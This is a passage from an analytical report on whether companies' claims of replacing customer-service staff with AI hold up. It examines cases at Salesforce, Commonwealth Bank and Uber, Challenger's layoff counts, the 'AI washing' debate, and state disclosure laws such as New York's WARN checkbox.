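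Salesforce later gave a different audience a gentler account of its workforce. The account emphasizes the support engineers who moved to growing parts of the business, and one section is titled "Reshaping, Not Reducing". But the account also says that Salesforce managed its headcount by "not backfilling other roles", which reduces the number of support jobs.

Salesforce is probably an example of a hiring freeze that AI made possible, since its AI has been shown to resolve customers' questions and the company says it stopped refilling posts as a result. It is not known how many of the 4,000 jobs this explains. Monthly case numbers from before 2025, and a count of the people the company dismissed, moved or didn't replace, would make that much easier to estimate.

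### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn cut involved just 45 jobs, but it is the only one of the four cases in which staff representatives could challenge the company's reasons before a tribunal.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said the bot also automated simple queries. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot.

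Even if the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as the bank said, that could hardly justify 45 job cuts. At the staffing rates used for Klarna, 45 representatives have about 1,060 hours a week for customers, or about 32 minutes for each of those 2,000 calls. That is far too long for the simple queries the bot was supposed to handle.

The number of calls the bot would have removed was also small for a bank of this size. IT Brief Australia reports that the bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day. If weekends are as busy as weekdays, the removed calls would be about 0.6% of the total, while the 45 jobs were 1.9% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

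The bank's public case relied on the number of calls, but it could have made a better argument about the time spent on each one. A bot that sorts calls could plausibly save representatives 11 seconds on each of those 350,000 weekly calls by finding out what the caller wants, which would free as much time as 45 people provide.

#### The dispute over call volumes

Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union asked for proof of the 2,000 figure but didn't get any, according to its *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*. It then took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

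A rise in calls doesn't disprove the bank's claim. If calls would otherwise have risen by 10,000 a week and the bot prevented 2,000 of them, the bot worked, but representatives still had 8,000 more calls to answer. The union called the claim "an outright lie" and later said it didn't stand up to the evidence in the dispute. The bank admitted less, telling Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that "the roles were not redundant". *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union's account of the reversal, says managers admitted failing to consider that the increase in calls would last for months.

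The bank apologised in August 2025 and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. Nobody has published how the bot affected the number or length of calls, so the reversal doesn't show that it failed.

#### Offshoring and later cuts

The union also suspected that the work was going abroad. It said the bank was hiring for similar roles, with messaging duties, at its Indian subsidiary, and the Commission ordered the bank to answer the union's questions about those roles. The clearest evidence of offshoring concerns technology jobs. In *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*, the Finance Sector Union says the bank admitted that it still needed some of the technology roles it was cutting in Australia but would fill them overseas.

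The bank has since made much larger cuts, mostly outside customer service. The union counted more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026 by September, many of them in technology, the same year the bank reported a record profit of A$11 billion. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles at the bank, and that the bank denied readvertising similar jobs in India. In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of parliamentary hearings where job cuts were expected to be a main subject. AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Ed Husic, accusing them of "cutting Australian jobs and getting that work done offshore".

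With such profits, the bank was under no financial pressure to save 45 salaries, but it was spending heavily on AI. In August 2026 it said it expected the benefits of AI to double over the next year and exceed what it invested, according to Broker Daily's *Business lending surges as CBA steps up AI* (2026). The benefits were presumably smaller a year earlier, at the time of the voice bot.

The bank said AI had taken over the work of the 45 jobs it cut. It appears instead to have cut them in the expectation that AI would take over the work, because it announced the cuts within weeks of introducing the bot and relied on a forecast that calls would stay low. Some of the work may also have been going to India, but the evidence for that comes from the union.

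### Uber

Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its customer-service arm, on 22 July 2026. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) reports that this was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI. Uber doesn't disclose the size of the team, so outsiders can't tell how many jobs it cut.

Uber promised to "embrace" AI, but it explained the cuts more fully in an internal memo, quoted in The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026). Megha Yethadka, who runs community operations, wrote that the organisation had become "too complex and siloed". She said the team had "made some strides" with AI but needed "an effective organisation to layer AI on". By this account, Uber was simplifying the team so that it could use more AI later. Yethadka did not say that AI was already doing the work of the people who were leaving.

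Uber's spokesperson gave three aims for the cut and listed AI last, after simpler operations and more in-person collaboration. HCAMag's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) went further, calling AI efficiency the "primary driver". Uber also told the team's remote workers to move near one of its main offices. Any who resign instead will shrink the team further without being counted as layoffs.

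Uber has not published its support AI's resolution rate, the number of contacts it handles or the hours it saves. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said productivity gains from AI weren't keeping up with Uber's spending on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber Cuts 23% of HR Team, Denies AI Was Behind Layoffs*. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget within four months, and it limited employees' spending on AI coding tools to $1,500 a month unless they got permission. But these figures mostly concern software development, so support AI could still be paying for itself.

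Uber's other cuts make AI look less important. In June the company cut 23% of its human-resources division, and NDTV reports that a spokesperson denied any connection to AI. In September Uber announced that it would cut 3,300 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, blamed too many layers of management and too much time spent on coordination. He said Uber would reinvest the savings in growth, including self-driving cars.

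Uber cut a tenth of its customer-service jobs in July and gave AI as one of the reasons. Six weeks later it announced a cut of a tenth across the whole company, citing organisation. Yethadka's complaint about a complex and siloed team would have fitted equally well in Khosrowshahi's letter. Uber would quite possibly have cut community operations by about this much without AI.

A 10% cut is nevertheless well within what AI can support. The 2020–21 assistant that suggested replies saved representatives about 13% of their time, and Uber has much better systems available. Uber either made the cut in anticipation of savings from AI or carried out a general reorganisation and attributed it to AI. Its statements fit both explanations. It would be easier to tell which is right if Uber published how many contacts each representative handled before and after July, and how many the AI resolved.

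### Comparing the four

| Company | Change in support staff | Published evidence of the AI's work | Closest kind of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Perhaps 3,000 to 2,300, including contractors | Two-thirds of chats in the first month | Work taken over by AI, and a hiring freeze |
| Salesforce | 9,000 to about 5,000 | 2.6 million conversations, 63% resolved | Hiring freeze made possible by AI, with part of the fall unexplained |
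| Commonwealth Bank | 45 cuts out of about 2,400, then withdrawn | A disputed claim of 2,000 fewer calls a week | Anticipatory cut |
| Uber | Down 10% from an undisclosed number | None | Anticipatory cut, or other causes with an AI label |

The two companies with the most evidence that their AI works say they shrank mainly by not replacing people who left, while the two that announced dismissals had much weaker evidence. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a reason to expect one. A company that relies on attrition can shrink gradually as the AI improves, and start hiring again if the AI performs worse than expected. Dismissals depend more on a forecast, because the company has to decide at a single point how many people it will need.

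No one has shown that any of the four companies lied. Klarna and Salesforce chose impressive numbers that made the effect on jobs easy to overestimate. Commonwealth Bank made a claim that it couldn't or wouldn't support with evidence, and Uber said little that anyone could check.

The quality of the evidence also depends on whether anyone could challenge the company's claims. Klarna and Salesforce chose which figures about their AI to release and did not have to explain how they reached them. At Commonwealth Bank, staff knew how busy the phones were, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal. The bank's claim about call volumes lasted only a few weeks. It is hard to know whether Salesforce's figure of 4,000 would have held up under the same questioning.

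### Which companies make the news

These four companies are not a representative sample. People know about Klarna and Salesforce because their chief executives boasted, and about Commonwealth Bank because it had to apologise. Journalists have nothing to report when a support centre quietly stops replacing staff who leave.

Commonwealth Bank could have cut the same 45 jobs without redundancies, and probably without headlines, by leaving vacancies unfilled. If its contact-centre staff left at 11% a year, the minimum rate implied by the American projections, about 22 would leave each month, so the cut would have taken roughly two months. The bank also had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail bank when it announced the cut, and it could have left some of those empty.

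Lists of examples have the same problem, and they can also include companies that did not say they were replacing workers with AI. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024, updated July 2026) collects companies that have "openly" admitted replacing staff. It includes Uber, which said only that it wanted to embrace AI, and the software company monday.com, whose managers said that their layoffs were not intended to replace employees with AI. The number of entries is therefore a count of announcements, not of companies that admitted replacing staff.

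The selection also makes AI seem to fail more often than it does. Two of these four companies turned back towards human staff in some way, but only 7% of the service leaders in Gartner's 2026 survey had rehired people after cuts. Suppose that 1,000 support centres cut staff because of AI and 50 of them later reverse the decision. If newspapers report 40 of the reversals and 40 of the 950 cuts that lasted, readers will think that half of such cuts fail, when the true share is 5%.

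The bias could also run the other way, because a company whose chatbot disappoints can start filling vacancies again without anyone outside hearing about that either. News reports therefore can't show whether AI usually succeeds or fails in support centres, and collecting more cases from the same newspapers wouldn't help.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Klarna makes it hard to argue that AI never takes over representatives' work, and Commonwealth Bank makes it hard to argue that companies cut jobs only once they know the AI can replace them. Cases can also show the order of events. Klarna's hiring freeze, for example, began before it launched its assistant. But cases can't show how common any of this is, or what would have happened without the AI, because there is no comparable company that had the same losses, share sale and growth with only human agents.

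## Layoff announcements that cite AI, and what firms gain from them

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers attribute to AI each month. In November 2026 there were 20,992, or 28% of the cuts announced that month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year there were 142,393, or 21% of the total. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began tracking it as a reason.

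### How Challenger counts

Challenger adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. It doesn't check whether the reason is true or whether the cuts later happen. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, says Challenger's report draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. CME Group advises reading the count with caution, partly because it doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from those planned for years ahead.

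Procter & Gamble, the Ohio consumer-goods company, said that by 2030 it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply jobs, and gave AI as one of the reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), Challenger's own summary, lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio for November, up from 2,304 and 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both increases. If so, one company's four-year plan also explains most of the rise in AI-attributed cuts, from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November.

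The earlier months were just as uneven. Employers attributed an average of about 16,100 cuts a month to AI from January to July, then about 2,900 a month from August to October. AI did not become less capable in August, so the monthly figures mostly reflect when large companies announce cuts.

Challenger also seems to put each cut under a single reason, since Human Resources Director adds the AI cuts to those blamed on economic conditions without overlap. Challenger may therefore count a company's whole cut under AI even if the company names AI as one of several reasons. The support centre in the earlier example lost 300 jobs, 135 of them because of AI, but it would add either 300 or nothing to the AI total.

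| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

AI's share of the cuts more than quadrupled, partly because the total fell. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92% after the federal cost-cutting drive of 2025. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been 12%. That is still a large increase, but it could mean either that AI caused more layoffs or that employers blamed AI for layoffs they would have explained differently a year earlier.

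### Why the count can't show customer-service losses

Challenger tracks 30 industries but does not sort cuts by occupation. Insurers, for example, announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. The people affected could be customer-service representatives, claims handlers or programmers. Representatives also work in so many industries that no single industry's total can be used to estimate cuts to their jobs.

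Customer-service representatives hold about 2% of private-sector jobs. If they accounted for the same share of this year's 142,393 AI-attributed job cuts, they would have lost about 2,800 jobs. The true number is probably higher, because customer service is unusually exposed to AI, but the count doesn't show how much higher.

The count also leaves out most of the ways support centres shrink, such as when a company does not replace people who resign or a contractor dismisses staff in Manila. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 71,825 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the three years to the end of 2025. The number of US customer-service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025 alone. Even if all the AI-attributed cuts had been representatives' jobs in that year, more than 58,000 of the lost jobs would need another explanation, such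 as offshoring or hiring freezes.

### The charge of AI washing

Critics argue that many employers who attribute layoffs to AI are not giving the real reason. They say that the companies had other reasons to cut staff, that the AI can't yet do the work, and that citing AI makes a layoff look better. Peter Cappelli, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, Paul Osterman of MIT, Forrester and the consultancy Oxford Economics have made versions of this argument.

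According to a report cited in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. He also thinks AI displaces some workers. Altman has a stake in both claims, because OpenAI benefits when companies believe its products can replace staff and when the public blames managers for the layoffs.

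Critics define AI washing differently. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) describes Forrester's definition as including layoffs made too early in the expectation of savings from AI. Counting these layoffs makes AI washing appear much more common, but an employer who openly says it is cutting staff in anticipation of those savings is telling the truth.

#### Other reasons for the cuts

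When a company links layoffs to AI, another reason is usually easy to find. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the corporate workforce would shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively". Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, which Jassy then attributed to "culture" and the extra layers of management that had built up during years of rapid growth. The company announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026.

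Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, mentioned AI in a memo before the layoffs and played it down afterwards. A company using AI as cover would have emphasized it when explaining the cuts, so Amazon is a poor example of AI washing, though it is often cited as one. Perhaps the memo was a sincere forecast and the cuts had another cause, or perhaps AI did contribute and Amazon preferred not to say so.

Amazon could also have been cutting staff to pay for AI. It expected its capital spending to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up 60% from the year before. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, cutting them would save $6 billion a year, or about 8% of the $75 billion increase. Those savings are too small for the spending alone to explain the cuts.

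A company that cites AI for layoffs may be telling the truth even if it had another reason to cut staff. For example, a company with too many managers may also have AI that answers half its customers. An outsider who learns that it has too many managers still doesn't know whether the AI is handling that work.

#### Whether the AI is ready

Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* argues that companies are making permanent staffing decisions based on limited pilots. In its 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Forrester sees this gap between belief and behaviour as a sign that AI is partly a cover.

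The two answers are compatible, though. If an AI assistant saves representatives 13% of their time, a manager could sincerely say that AI isn't a replacement for employees and still hire fewer of them. If a company slows hiring because it is unsure what AI will do, AI is a cause of the slowdown, even if it has not yet done any work.

The objection is stronger when the cut is very large. Block, a payments company, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its workforce, according to a CNBC report that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, linked the decision to AI. For AI alone to justify a cut of that size, it would have to save almost half of all working hours across engineering, sales, finance and support. The most staff time saved in the support-centre trials described earlier was 39%, and only on the contacts in the trial. Block must have been relying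 partly on future improvements in AI, or cutting staff partly for other reasons.

Many other companies have gained little from AI so far, and Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some executives who see no gain are cutting jobs anyway. But company-wide figures are a poor guide to customer service, where AI systems already finish many conversations without staff. The claim that AI isn't ready is therefore weaker for a support centre than for a legal department. Layoffs in customer service are better judged by whether the company's AI saves enough hours to account for the jobs cut.

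#### Whether the AI story pays

Investors may react better to a company that says AI has made it more efficient than to one that says its sales are falling. The hiring managers in Resume.org's poll endorsed roughly this reason for emphasising AI. Bose, citing CBS News, says that companies that present layoffs as part of an AI strategy often see their share prices rise.

The price rises don't seem to have lasted. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) summarises a CNBC count of 23 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average. Nike was down about 35% and Salesforce about 32%.

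This is weak evidence that the AI story backfires. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would be down about a third of the time. The 25% average fall also leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. If those ten had risen by 32.5% on average, equal investments in all 23 would have broken even overall. The sample is also unclear, because Briefs describes all 23 as members of the S&P 500 index of large US companies but lists Fiverr, which isn't in the index, among those that fell most.

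The share prices were also affected by everything else that happened between the announcement and May. Nike's depends on how many shoes it sells, and Salesforce's on whether investors think AI will compete with its software. Economists usually deal with this by looking at only a day or two around the announcement and removing the effect of the wider market:

*abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)*

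Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the layoffs and the share rises by 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%.

Even that would not show how much citing AI is worth, because investors may like layoffs whatever the reason. The right comparison is with similar layoffs that companies explained in other ways. If those had an average abnormal return of 1.5%, mentioning AI would be worth 0.3 percentage points, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. Part of that could be a reasonable response to real savings from AI rather than a reward for spin.

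The charge of AI washing depends on what executives expected when they wrote the announcement. An executive may cite AI in the hope of pleasing investors and turn out to be wrong. But if citing AI reliably pleased investors, we would expect far more companies to do it. Employers gave other reasons for 79% of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, and in November they blamed economic conditions for 25,107 cuts, more than they blamed on AI. Amazon, which sells AI services and would have been believed if it had cited AI, instead talked about layers of management.

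### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

Companies also have reasons to hide AI's role. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a repost of a *WIRED* article, points out that a company can damage its reputation by saying it is replacing people with AI. Zillman cites a survey of nearly 5,000 Americans in which 71% were worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

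For a support centre, the first problem is its own staff. If representatives hear that a chatbot caused the last round of cuts, the best ones may leave before the next round, and the rest have little reason to improve the chatbot by correcting its answers. Customers who already dislike talking to AI may assume that service is about to get worse. Politicians may also question the company, as they questioned Australia's banks.

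A company can try to satisfy both investors and staff by telling investors about savings from AI and staff about a simpler organisation. Salesforce did something similar when its chief executive spoke of needing "less heads" and the company later wrote about "reshaping" its workforce. Such statements can each be accurate while emphasising different things, so it is risky to judge how often AI causes layoffs from only one type of document, such as earnings calls or letters to employees.

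### New York's layoff notices

New York asks employers about AI when they report large layoffs. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 50 staff to warn the state before such layoffs. Since March 2025, the form they file has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick it must name the technology.

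In almost a year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. No employer ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The total was still zero in May 2026, according to National Law Review's look back at the first year, *New York WARN Act* (2026).

If these 162 employers answered truthfully and were typical, the share of employers making AI-related mass layoffs would probably be below 2%. Nationally, employers attributed 4.7% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a few very large companies can account for many AI-attributed cuts. But it is still surprising that no employer in New York ticked the box.

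National Law Review offers two explanations: AI may not be contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it may be contributing without employers reporting it. Employers can easily leave the box on the form empty. They may doubt whether they have to answer, because the legislature did not change the WARN Act itself when the state added the question. The form also doesn't clearly define automation or explain whether AI has to be the only cause. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told *Newsweek* that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clearer guidance (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

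Some employers could also honestly leave the box empty. A company that cuts jobs because it expects to automate them could say that automation hasn't contributed yet. A contract call centre might dismiss 200 people because its client has installed a chatbot and ended the contract. For the contractor, the reason is the loss of the contract, and employers in New York have given "contract termination" as a reason. The client dismisses nobody and files no notice. Support centres that shrink by not replacing people who leave don't file one either.

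The count of zero suggests that employers are much less willing to name AI on a government form, where doing so brings them no benefit, than in an announcement to investors. It doesn't prove that the companies citing AI elsewhere were lying.

### The risk of misleading investors

Statements to investors can have legal consequences too, because US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces that law, penalised two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. Those cases concerned what the firms were selling, but the same rule could apply to statements about layoffs. If a company told investors that AI was resolving half of its support contacts when the true figure was a tenth, it would be misstating something that affects its future costs.

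A case over a forecast would be much harder to bring. An executive who says "we expect AI to let us work with fewer people" makes a false statement only if the executive doesn't expect that, and US law gives companies extra protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Uber's statement that it was cutting staff to "embrace" AI is even less legally risky, because it is hard to think of evidence that would disprove it.

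Legal risk may therefore make companies' announcements vaguer. A regulator or union can check a precise claim, such as Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 fewer calls a week. A company worried about that scrutiny can omit the number and still imply that AI justified the cuts.

### Laws and bills on disclosure

Two other states have written AI into their layoff laws. According to Giella, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires mass-layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September, requires employers to say when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, and requires the state to publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties and size thresholds unchanged, so small layoffs will remain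 outside it. The starting date is 1 January 2027 according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026), but July 2027 according to Giella.

New York's legislature has gone further by asking about hiring. In June 2026 both houses passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). An earlier description of the proposal in National Law Review includes positions left unfilled, which layoff notices never cover. The bill's sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act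 on AI workforce legislation* (2026) describes lawmakers pressing her again in early September.

Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice before a "technological displacement", describe the tasks they were automating and name the supplier of the AI. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. Employers who wilfully broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000 a day, and any violator could lose state grants and tax incentives for five years.

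At the US median wage for representatives, 90 days of full-time pay is about $11,000 a person, or $1.1 million for a team of 100. An employer could avoid paying that by attributing the cut to weak demand. The bill covers displacement that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", so the employer would have considerable room to argue. The bill would help workers when AI plainly took over their jobs, but it would also give employers a new reason to deny AI's role, and the state would need access to the company's contact records to catch a false denial.

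Congress has not yet passed a national rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and House members introduced their version in June 2026. The bill's count of jobs left unfilled because of AI would be especially useful for customer service. The Keep Call Centers in America bill, also before Congress, would require companies to tell callers where the representative is and whether callers are dealing with AI. That would help customers, but a company could comply without revealing how many people its AI had replaced.

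### Mislabelled layoffs and real displacement

A company that lies about the reason for one layoff may still be replacing workers with AI elsewhere, so exposing the lie would not show that AI displaces nobody. For example, a retailer could falsely blame AI for closing a loss-making warehouse, while its chatbot did enough customer-service work that the retailer did not need to replace 50 representatives who left.

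Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims of AI replacing workers en masse don't match the labour data: "Simply put, we are not seeing that". The data are good evidence against mass replacement, but they can't show whether AI caused the announced cuts. Those cuts total 142,393 jobs, about 0.1% of private-sector employment, and would barely register in national statistics even if AI had caused all of them.

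Employers can also fail to mention AI when it does cause layoffs. Suppose they announce 1,000 job cuts and attribute 200 to AI, but AI caused only 100 of those 200. If AI also caused 100 of the other 800, for which employers cited restructuring or a lost contract, then it caused 200 cuts in total. The reported figure would be correct even though half of the AI labels were false. If AI caused none of the other 800, the reported figure would be double the true number. Finding more examples of AI washing would not show which case is true, because the two cases differ only in the 800 cuts that employers did not attribute to AI.
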